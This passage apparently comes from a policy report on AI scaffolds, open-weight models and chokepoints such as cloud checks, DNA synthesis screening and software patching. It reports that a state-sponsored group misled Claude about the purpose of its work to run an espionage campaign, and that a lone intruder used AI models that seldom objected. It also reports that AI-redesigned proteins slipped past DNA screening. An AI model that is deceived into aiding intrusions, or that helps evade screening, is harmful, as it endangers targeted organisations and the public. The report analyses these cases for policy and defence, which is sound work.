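| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 3.2% | 9.5% | 6.3 |

No scaffold was best for every model. The scaffold that gave GPT-6 Astra its highest score gave Claude Opus 5 its lowest. Li and colleagues traced many of the differences to how the scaffolds handle errors. One scaffold stops when a model repeats the same failing action, and this ended 48 of Kimi K3's runs because the model kept leaving out part of a request to edit a file. Another sets no time limit on commands, so 34 runs waited for a command that never finished.

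*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a leaderboard with an even larger gap, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 percent with one scaffold and 34 percent with another.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found much smaller effects. They point out that most such comparisons run each combination of model and scaffold once, although an agent's results vary when it repeats the same tasks. They ran seven models under three scaffolds and repeated many of the runs. On 45 hard programming tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median of 13 percent of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. On a larger set of tasks with four of the models, Anthropic's commercial scaffold, Claude Code, scored an average of 0.2 points higher than mini-SWE-agent, a free scaffold with a single tool. But a third scaffold was 14 points ahead of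 mini-SWE-agent with one model and 9 points behind it with another.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar result for three open-weight models on 642 programming tasks. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3 percent of the variation in outcomes, the model 2.7 percent and the task 32 percent. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), which used somewhat older models, found that Claude Code and Codex had no significant advantage over METR's own general scaffolds, even though Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned the two commercial scaffolds for their own models.

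These findings are compatible if the largest gaps come from scaffolds that suit a model or a task badly. A competent scaffold would then perform much better than a badly suited one, but the best scaffold would add little more. That would make scaffolds harder to control, because if a government kept the most elaborate products from an assembler, he could use mini-SWE-agent instead and lose very little.

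Scaffolds can also change the cost of a task. In the most extreme cases Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found, a specialised scaffold matched a general one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about tenfold a year, so that saving would equal about two years of price declines. The comparison depends on one general scaffold, which may be unusually wasteful. Cheaper attempts would help an attacker who can keep trying until one works.

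### Whether the base model remains the limit

One objection is that scaffolds only bring out what a model can already do. The Terminal-Bench results partly support this. Kimi K3 scored lower with its best scaffold than Claude, GPT or GLM-5.3 did with their worst, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored below 10 percent with every scaffold. Better models also score much higher with the same scaffold. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that one scaffold solved 49.0 percent of a set of programming tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2 percent with Claude Opus 4.

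Goemans and colleagues accept that the base model still matters, but argue that scaffolds make cheaper and more widely available models more capable, so more people can reach a dangerous level of capability even if the highest level stays the same. Whether this happens depends on the task. For example, a better scaffold may make an open model good enough to attack a poorly defended company but not a well-defended one.

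It is less clear whether better models need less scaffolding. In the same survey, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 20 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but about 4 points for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The later models were solving about three-quarters of the tasks, so there was less room for improvement. The scores also came from different sources, which may have run the test differently.

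In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted before the experiment that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results contradicted this. On the harder questions in GAIA, a test for general assistants, the scores of Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, differed by 28 points between scaffolds. That gap excludes runs spoiled by a software defect, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. Its exact size is uncertain because Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning and gave one scaffold different tools from the others.

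A simple calculation shows how both patterns can occur. Suppose a task fails if any step fails, and a scaffold corrects half of the model's errors.

| Steps that the model gets right | Steps in the task | Success without the scaffold's repairs | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 36% | 60% |
| 99% | 20 | 82% | 90% |
| 99% | 200 | 13% | 37% |

On the 20-step task, the scaffold adds 9 points for the better model and 24 for the weaker one. On a task ten times as long, it adds 23 for the better model. Real errors are not independent, and an agent can sometimes recover from a mistake by itself. Still, the figures suggest that scaffolds will remain useful as long as better models lead people to attempt longer tasks. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) describes much the same pattern, in which extra structure makes up for weaknesses on short problems and lets stronger models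 handle complex ones.

### Models that write their own scaffolds

In one experiment, models rewrote their own scaffolds, starting from Xu's 49-line program. A model worked through 60 tasks, read the complete records and scores, and revised the scaffold that was running it. After five rounds with new tasks each time, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored about 5 points higher on unseen tasks than with the original program, roughly matching their performance in their usual commercial scaffolds, Codex and Claude Code. Weaker models from the same families did worse, with GLM-5.3-Flash gaining less than 2 points and GPT-5.6 Luna ending up below where it started.

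The GLM-5.3 result matters for controls because anyone can download the model's weights. A user with enough hardware and suitable tasks could repeat the process without publishing the result or getting a scaffold from anyone else.

A strong model can also write a scaffold for a weaker one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave strong models 195 questions with answers, from four tests of reasoning about what other people believe. The best scaffold raised the smaller GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy on the full tests from 49 to 91 percent. Most of the improvement came from moving unreliable reasoning into ordinary code and using a different procedure for each kind of question. On one test, the strong models found rules that determined the answers, so the gain on that test may not carry over to less regular problems.

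Scaffolds make it less effective for a provider to withdraw a hosted model, because someone could use the model to build a scaffold and, after losing access, run it with a weaker open-weight model. Distillation has a similar effect but, unlike a scaffold, requires extra training of the weaker model.

Developers can sometimes train a model to do without its scaffold. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports experiments in which models trained to imitate a scaffolded model of the same size did not match its performance, while larger models narrowed or closed the gap. Some scaffolds may therefore become unnecessary because the next model can perform as well without them, and controlling those scaffolds would then no longer restrict the capability.

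### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented misuse of a scaffold is the espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

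The group's framework around Claude Code divided each operation into smaller jobs, assigned them to copies of the model and kept track of the results across several days. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as the move from observation to attack and the choice of data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

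The tools were mostly open-source, standard programs that security professionals use to test networks. Anthropic wrote that the group's own programming "focused on integration rather than novel capabilities". Because the result was software, the group could reuse it against another target.

Anthropic is the only source for most of these details, and it could see only what happened on its own service. It does not explain how it calculated the 80 to 90 percent. That figure measures the division of labour and does not show that the model made the group more successful. A team of experienced hackers might have achieved the same result more slowly. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and systems nobody had updated.

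The case is stronger evidence for controls on hosted models than for controls on scaffolds. Nobody could have denied the group its framework, because it wrote its own. Anthropic could cut off the group's access to the model, and spent ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts as it found them. The operators at first avoided detection by misleading Claude about the purpose of the work, but the volume of their activity eventually led to their detection.

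A later case involved much less skill. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He gave vague instructions and let the agent work out most of the details. He also edited his CV on a computer he was using for the attacks, which is how investigators learned his name. The two models objected only ten times in more than 1,000 sessions, because his requests looked like those of a security professional testing a client's systems.

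Uren argues that he could now do the same with an open-weight model on his own machine, so governments should concentrate on improving defences. Nobody has repeated the attacks with such a model to check. The claim is plausible for simple break-ins, given what open models have done in tests, but less so for well-defended targets.

### What a copied scaffold passes on

The Bucy report ranked active teaching far above documents and finished products, and the rules on technical assistance that followed apply to a person or company that helps someone else. A published scaffold passes on know-how as a software component, without a teacher. Its author may have learned by trial and error how long to wait for a command or when to make the model check its work. A user can copy the program for free and benefit from those lessons without understanding them or contacting the author.

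Rules aimed at active teaching therefore have little left to restrict where general-purpose scaffolds are concerned. American dual-use controls would not normally cover a published scaffold anyway, because they exclude published information. Keeping a scaffold secret is not reliable either, since even a company with a strong reason to protect one may fail. Gundlach and colleagues note that the scaffold behind Claude Code leaked by accident in March 2026.

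However, a copied scaffold does not always work well. The scaffold and model have to suit each other, as Kimi K3's repeated failures show, so a leaked scaffold is less useful if its developer tuned it closely to a model that the recipient cannot run. The user also has to connect the scaffold to the task. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same scaffold scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4 percent with a complete one. The people who wrote the complete connection supplied integration know-how that the scaffold lacked.

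Much of the remaining know-how is specific to particular subjects. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) says that improving a scaffold still takes substantial human expertise in each kind of task. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) examined scaffolds that agents had adapted to eight programming languages. The scaffolds shared a general approach but almost none of their detailed machinery. A scaffold tuned for repairing programs may therefore be of little use for planning a chemical process.

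Automated improvement needs a way to tell success from failure. Xu's models had 300 automatically graded practice tasks, and those of Qian and colleagues had 195 questions with known answers. Programming suits this approach because a computer can run the program and test it. Hacking also suits it, because an intruder quickly finds out whether a password works. But somebody trying to make a biological weapon would have to do slow, dangerous laboratory work to find out whether the AI agent's advice was right.

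Private data can be just as hard to replace. Goemans and colleagues say that records of undisclosed software flaws or data on unpublished pathogens, for example, could make a model more dangerous. They cite Davidson and colleagues' claim that specialised data can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute, though Davidson and colleagues thought some of their own highest estimates implausible. Access to such data is a possible chokepoint whatever the size of the gain.

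Rules on technical assistance therefore still have some use. They could apply to a consultant who adapts a scaffold for a foreign military customer, supplies test cases and explains the failures. But the customer needs less of the consultant's time if the general scaffold is free, and none if an agent can adapt it without help.

### Controls on scaffolds

Governments could place duties on companies that sell unusually capable agents. Goemans and colleagues suggest that a company whose system can do much more than the model it uses should test the system for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards, as many model developers do. They consider this especially important for systems built for programming, AI research or computer security. Most companies that build on these models, such as those making legal assistants or language-learning apps, would have no such duty.

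Regulators would need to decide which systems qualify, and studies of scaffolds suggest this will be difficult. If the duty applied to any system that scored 12 points higher than its base model running in a simple loop, Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect that difference only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it could detect a 5-point difference four times in five. The result would also depend on the model, so a seller whose scaffold works with many models would have to test several of them.

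A company that runs the agent on its own computers can keep monitoring customers after the sale, although it may learn little from individual requests, as the Addis Ababa case shows. If the customer runs both the model and the scaffold, the seller can test the product beforehand and refuse some buyers, but it cannot see how the product is then used. Free scaffolds have no seller to regulate. Goemans and colleagues also discuss registering or authorising organisations that develop advanced systems, and concede that this works poorly for open-weight models.

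Model developers can allow for future scaffolds before release. Davidson and colleagues recommended testing each model with the best scaffolds available and leaving a safety margin for better ones. In 2023, for example, Anthropic counted a dangerous task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten. Goemans and colleagues add that developers should watch public code and research for new scaffolds and retest their models. If a retest goes badly, the provider of a hosted model can tighten its safeguards, but the safety margin for an open-weight model has to be large enough at release.

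Disclosure norms have to help evaluators without helping attackers, and these aims conflict. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* calls for researchers to describe the scaffold behind every score, since readers cannot otherwise tell what the model contributed. Li and colleagues went further and published their code and records of all 6,204 scored runs. This helps evaluators, but publishing a scaffold tuned for breaking into networks would help attackers too. A researcher could publish the scores and general design of such a scaffold and give the working version only to evaluators and defenders. Withholding it would hinder even attackers who run their own models, but only until somebody published an equivalent or an agent wrote one.

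Sites that host code could remove scaffolds built for crime. As with altered models, this would mainly hinder unskilled people who do not already have a copy. General scaffolds would have to stay, because programmers use them for ordinary work, and many attack tools have legitimate uses in security testing. Removing the simplest scaffolds would be pointless, since a programmer could retype 49 lines in a few minutes. Removal is more useful against large, specialised scaffolds, which take longer to rebuild and whose purpose is easier to recognise.

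Agent identifiers would work at the other end, where an agent connects to somebody else's system. Goemans and colleagues include them among the measures for tracing agents' actions to those responsible. A bank, for example, could require each agent to present an identifier linked to a verified customer before it moves money. This check would work even if the agent ran on the customer's own hardware, because the agent would still need the bank's permission. But like the drone identifiers in Remote ID, agent identifiers would mainly cover people who choose to comply. An intruder looking for an unsecured way into a network does not ask permission, and an agent without an identifier can pretend to be a person unless the service checks for that too.

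A rule modelled on the intrusion-software controls would require a licence to export scaffolds specially designed to run attacks, as well as updates and technical support for them. The framework used in the 2025 espionage campaign would probably fit that description, but its makers did not buy it from an exporter. The rule would not cover general coding agents, although Claude Code was at the centre of that campaign. The rule would mainly be useful against companies that sell finished attack systems to governments. It would apply even if the customer ran the model on its own hardware, and refusing updates could gradually make a specialised product less useful. Someone who downloaded a free scaffold, or had an open-weight model write one, would not need a licensed seller.

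## What an assembler still needs from others

Someone with an open-weight model and a good scaffold can use them without their makers' permission, but he still needs machines that can run the model. To make a weapon he also needs materials, and to break into a network he needs one with an unpatched flaw. All of these depend on other people, some of whom could refuse him or notice what he is doing.

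### Memory for a large model

A model's weights must fit in the memory of the machines that run it, which are usually accelerators, chips built for AI arithmetic. A model with P parameters stored at b bits each fills P × b ÷ 8 bytes. Kimi K3, the open model that completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they fill 1,400 gigabytes. A common type of accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes at least 18 accelerators of that type.

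| Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | 80-gigabyte accelerators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 terabytes | 70 |
| 8 | 2.8 terabytes | 35 |
| 4 | 1.4 terabytes | 18 |
| 2 | 0.7 terabytes | 9 |

Storing each parameter in fewer bits rounds it more coarsely, which eventually makes the answers worse. Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, stored most of the model at 4 bits and the rest more precisely. The chipmaker AMD (2026) reports that the published weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, which would fill 20 of the 80-gigabyte accelerators. AMD ran the model on eight of its own accelerators, each with 288 gigabytes of memory.

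For each token it produces, Kimi K3 uses only 16 of the 896 specialised networks in each of its main layers, or about 103 billion parameters in all. All the networks still have to stay in memory, because the next token may use different ones. An owner who keeps them on a disk instead has to wait while the computer fetches them.

An assembler with one job can manage with much less hardware than a business that serves many customers at once. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for commercial use, according to the rental company Thunder Compute. A commenter on Moonshot AI's download page puts the cheapest sensible system at 16 small desktop machines, which cost about $100,000 from ordinary retailers. Another commenter guesses that a cluster of server processors costing at least $10,000 could produce close to 5 tokens a second. A third suggests an old computer that reads the weights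 from disk and produces 0.05 tokens a second.

These are users' estimates, but they show how spending more money saves time. An agent writing a million tokens would take 2.3 days at 5 tokens a second and 231 days at 0.05. The slower machine might be adequate for getting a few answers, but it would be useless for breaking into a network whose owner installs updates every month. Most individuals can't afford $100,000, but a state or a successful criminal gang easily can.

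### Smaller models and rented machines

Many tasks do not need the largest model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Such a card has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 60 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each. Epoch AI cautions that developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests, so the real lag may be longer.

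A small model can also make up for some of its weakness by working longer on each problem. Goemans and colleagues cite a method that generates many answers and repeatedly combines them. Using this method, a model with 4 billion parameters matched OpenAI's much more capable o3-mini on some tests. At 16 bits per parameter, that model takes up 8 gigabytes, so it fits on a good laptop. The method uses extra running time in place of expensive memory, and an assembler may have plenty of time.

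The assembler can also rent hardware. In *Kimi K3*, Vast.ai rents out accelerators on demand that can run the full model. At an assumed $5 an hour for each accelerator, eight would cost $6,720 for a week. Renting therefore removes most of the financial barrier, but it involves a company that takes payment, keeps an account and could refuse the customer. Someone who buys a gaming card leaves no trace that distinguishes him from millions of gamers.

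### Checks on cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American companies that rent out cloud computing, and their foreign resellers, to run customer identification programmes for foreign customers. Banks already have to identify their customers, and BIS, the department's export control bureau, compared the information cloud providers would collect with the "Know Your Customer" requirements in other industries. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

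The rule never took effect, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as a proposal. Slack, Duffy and colleagues warned in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that it could be burdensome and that its definition of cloud infrastructure extended to services such as website address lookup. The reporting duty would also not have covered an assembler who downloads a finished model, because he does not need to train one.

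Export law has a similar gap. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that American rules do not generally stop a data centre from renting chips to a customer in a country where it could not legally send them. Cloud companies have based their compliance work on that understanding for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites reports that China could rent the equivalent of 670,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would increase its supply of advanced AI computing by about 60 percent.

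The bill the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 would let the Commerce Department control such rentals. The Senate's version covers only rented infrastructure, and only customers connected with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, whereas IAPS thinks the House text could also reach hosted AI models. Supporters such as FDD Action (2026) also want to require providers to check their customers. A separate bill, which IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes, would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily.

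By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put language on remote access into the annual defence bill, but it was not yet law (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). In November, International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were already hurrying to secure computing abroad in case the rules changed.

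Most of these measures are meant to slow Chinese companies that need thousands of chips for months. They would do little to stop somebody in Ohio from renting eight accelerators for a weekend to run a downloaded model. Requiring all providers to identify every customer would cover that person, but they could evade the rule by using a foreign provider or somebody else's identity.

Goemans and colleagues discuss how a provider could detect misuse after accepting a customer. If the provider runs the model for the customer, an automated filter could save and inspect only the records that strongly suggest misuse. If the customer rents a bare machine and installs their own software, inspecting the work without exposing private data would require better privacy technology than exists now. The provider could instead watch for unusual amounts of computing, since searching code for security flaws takes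 a lot of it, but many legitimate jobs do too.

They think such signals would work best in combination, and a calculation with invented figures suggests why. Suppose one customer in 100,000 is dangerous, and each of two warning signs appears for 80 percent of dangerous customers and 1 percent of the rest. If a provider with 100,000 customers investigates everyone who shows one particular sign, it will investigate about 1,000 honest customers and have an 80 percent chance of catching the dangerous one. If it investigates only customers who show both signs, and the signs are independent, it will investigate about 10 honest customers and have a 64 percent chance of catching the dangerous one. Honest security researchers would probably show both signs, so the provider would investigate more honest customers than this calculation predicts.

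The main objection is privacy, because businesses rent computers to process medical records and trade secrets, often under contracts or laws that forbid the provider to look at the data. Goemans and colleagues cite a critic who considers customer checks incompatible with privacy rules, and they doubt that providers could monitor content on the necessary scale legally or at a reasonable cost. Providers would also have to share warnings with one another, since a customer rejected by one can go to another.

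### Orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who gets a DNA sequence from an AI model still needs the physical DNA. Laboratories usually order DNA from companies that make it to specification, and those companies can screen each order. Software compares the requested sequence with a list of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, a specialist reviews the order and asks who the customer is and what the DNA is for. The company can then fill the order, refuse it or report it.

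Companies began screening voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to concern over a 2002 experiment in which scientists built a virus from synthetic DNA. Private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and government guidance followed. Under the American guidance described in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, resellers and customers, as well as manufacturers, should check who receives such sequences and keep records when they pass them on.

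On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy on synthetic DNA purchases that carries penalties. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, once the policy is fully in force in October 2027, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

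The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. New machines must block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This resembles the locks that DJI once built into its drones, except that a manufacturer that removes the lock can't remain a certified supplier. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

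The largest gap is that the policy applies only to people who take federal money. A private company or an individual can still buy from a supplier that screens nothing. NTI wants Congress to extend the checks to every supplier that sells in the United States, and bills in both chambers would move in that direction. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), whose signatories include life scientists and former White House officials, called for mandatory screening in June.

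*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal Science, gives other experts' criticisms. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that suppliers do not have to screen pieces shorter than 50 units. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use, and that some ways of altering a pathogen do not require making its DNA from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change real progress but was unsure whether NIST would get the money to carry it out.

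Britain has relied on guidance from October 2024 that asks but does not require suppliers to screen orders and customers. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding duties for suppliers and makers of benchtop machines as part of a Biotech Act. The European Parliament and member governments must adopt the act before it can take effect. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet them. Suppliers that do not sell to Americans would not have this incentive.

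### What tests of screening have found

In 2023 Esvelt's group at MIT, with the FBI's approval, sent disguised orders for parts of a dangerous virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 filled them. The suppliers had no legal duty to refuse the orders, and the result shows that their voluntary screening was easy to get past. It does not mean that a novice could have produced the virus, because the parts were harmless by themselves.

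Researchers led by Microsoft reported another weakness in 2025. They used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that the corresponding DNA looked unfamiliar, and several screening programs missed many of the designs. After their developers updated them, the programs caught about 97 percent of the designs that seemed most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so the researchers could only predict which would be harmful. Righetti and colleagues conclude that screening has to keep up with AI and can use AI to do it.

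The funder Sentinel Bio has proposed that by 2030 more than 80 percent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80 percent of suppliers screened and each of those caught 90 percent of dangerous orders, a supplier chosen at random would stop a dangerous order 72 percent of the time. Someone who placed dangerous orders with five suppliers would have an 81 percent chance of getting at least one through, but also a 99.8 percent chance of being flagged by at least one supplier.

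Screening at that level would therefore do little to stop a buyer, but it would work well as a warning if suppliers report what they flag and the police follow it up. It also depends on the buyer not knowing who screens, so Monrad and colleagues want governments and companies to avoid publishing details that would help him find a careless supplier. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) argues that the authorities lack the awareness and enforcement capacity to keep pace as technical barriers fall.

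### Explosives precursors

The European Union has regulated another set of dual-use materials, explosives precursors, for longer. People can turn these chemicals into homemade bombs, but many also have everyday uses in homes, gardens and workshops. Under rules that have applied since February 2021, members of the public may not buy certain chemicals above set concentrations unless their country issues licences, though they can still buy weaker products. Sellers must check the identity and trade of business customers and report suspicious transactions within 24 hours, and online marketplaces also have duties under the rules.

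These rules replaced an earlier set from 2014. When the European Commission reviewed the earlier set in 2017, it reported that fewer of the chemicals were on the market and that the police were receiving more reports of suspicious purchases, thefts and losses, and it concluded that the rules had helped to reduce the threat. The evidence for that conclusion is thin, because a new duty to report would itself be expected to increase reports, and nobody can count the bombers who gave up. Bombers still attacked Paris, Brussels and Manchester with homemade explosives while those rules were in force. The Commission tightened them partly because countries applied them so differently that a buyer could look for the country with the weakest controls.

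A purchase record does little good if nobody acts on it, as a case from before the rules shows. Some months before the July 2011 attacks in Norway, customs officers gave the security service a list of people who had bought from a Polish chemicals dealer. The list included Anders Behring Breivik, who had made one small purchase. The service did not look into him before he bombed government offices in Oslo and shot dozens of people at a youth camp.

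DNA should be easier to supervise than garden chemicals. Its buyers are mostly laboratories, it has far fewer sellers, and a supplier can read the sequence being ordered, whereas a shop assistant has to guess from a customer's manner. But everyone in the European Union who sells a restricted chemical has to obey the law, while most DNA suppliers worldwide can still decide for themselves whether to screen orders.

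### Repairing the targets

Someone assembling hacking tools still needs a target with a weakness, though they don't need any materials delivered. Defenders who get a capable model before attackers do can start finding and fixing flaws earlier.

The largest attempt in 2026 was Anthropic's release of Mythos to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in about five months before an open model caught up. The affected software makers would have had to fix about 67 flaws a day to repair them all in that time. AI can also help with repairs. In the final of a US Defense Department competition in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. A maintainer still has to check that a repair does not break something else.

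Partial repair may achieve little. Suppose a break-in has three stages, and an attacker can use any of four flaws at each stage. If defenders repair half of all flaws at random, each stage has a 94 percent chance of keeping at least one flaw, and the attacker can get through all three stages 82 percent of the time. If they repair nine in ten, the attacker gets through 4 percent of the time. A programme that finds thousands of flaws could therefore leave attackers nearly as capable as before unless it finds most of the flaws that matter in a given system.

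Users also have to install the fixes. Attackers learn from a fix where the flaw was, and AI has shortened the time they need to exploit it. The table below gives the share of machines still vulnerable when a working exploit appears, if half of the remaining users install the fix in each period.

| Time from the fix to a working exploit | Half install every 7 days | Half install every 2 days |
|---|---|---|
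| 28 days | 6% | Less than 0.1% |
| 7 days | 50% | 9% |
| 1 day | 91% | 71% |

Weekly updates were tolerable when an exploit took a month to write, but when it takes a day, even users who install updates quickly are mostly too late. In Epoch AI's Firefox test, the fixes had not yet shipped, so every user was still vulnerable. Shipping a fix as soon as its code becomes public would remove the delay before release, but would leave less time for testing.

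### Whether it matters that the model is open

Righetti and colleagues' case for physical chokepoints holds whether the model is open or closed. A DNA supplier can apply the same check whether the customer used a hosted model, a downloaded one or a textbook. The check does not depend on a developer's promises, and nobody can remove it by retraining a model. They make the same case for supervising cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers. Repaired software also resists attack whichever model the attacker uses.

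Intervening at the last step also gives the authorities time to act, at least in biology. A supplier needs days to make and ship DNA, and the trials with novices showed that the buyer needs much longer to do anything with it. A cyberattack leaves less time, since an intruder can copy a company's files in an afternoon.

Many harms, including fraud, blackmail and data theft, involve no physical step and need only a computer and a victim. Banks can delay suspicious payments and companies can repair their software, but nobody is there to intervene when a lonely pensioner answers a criminal's messages. For these uses, the remaining controls are mostly on payments and on computing power, which a gaming card can supply.

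Uneven rules between countries weaken control even where assembly requires a physical step. An assembler can order DNA from the country with the weakest screening, since it is small enough to post anywhere. Customs officers cannot tell what sequence a tube contains, so a country with strict rules still depends on screening by suppliers abroad.

Defenders also differ in their resources. A large bank can test its software with the newest model and install fixes overnight. A small hospital may run scanners whose maker no longer updates them, and it cannot switch them off while patients are waiting. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that both use, and a volunteer who receives 200 accurate bug reports from a model in a week has more work than he can do. Early access to new models helps such defenders only if it comes with money or staff. An attacker with an open model can choose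 to target the hospital first.
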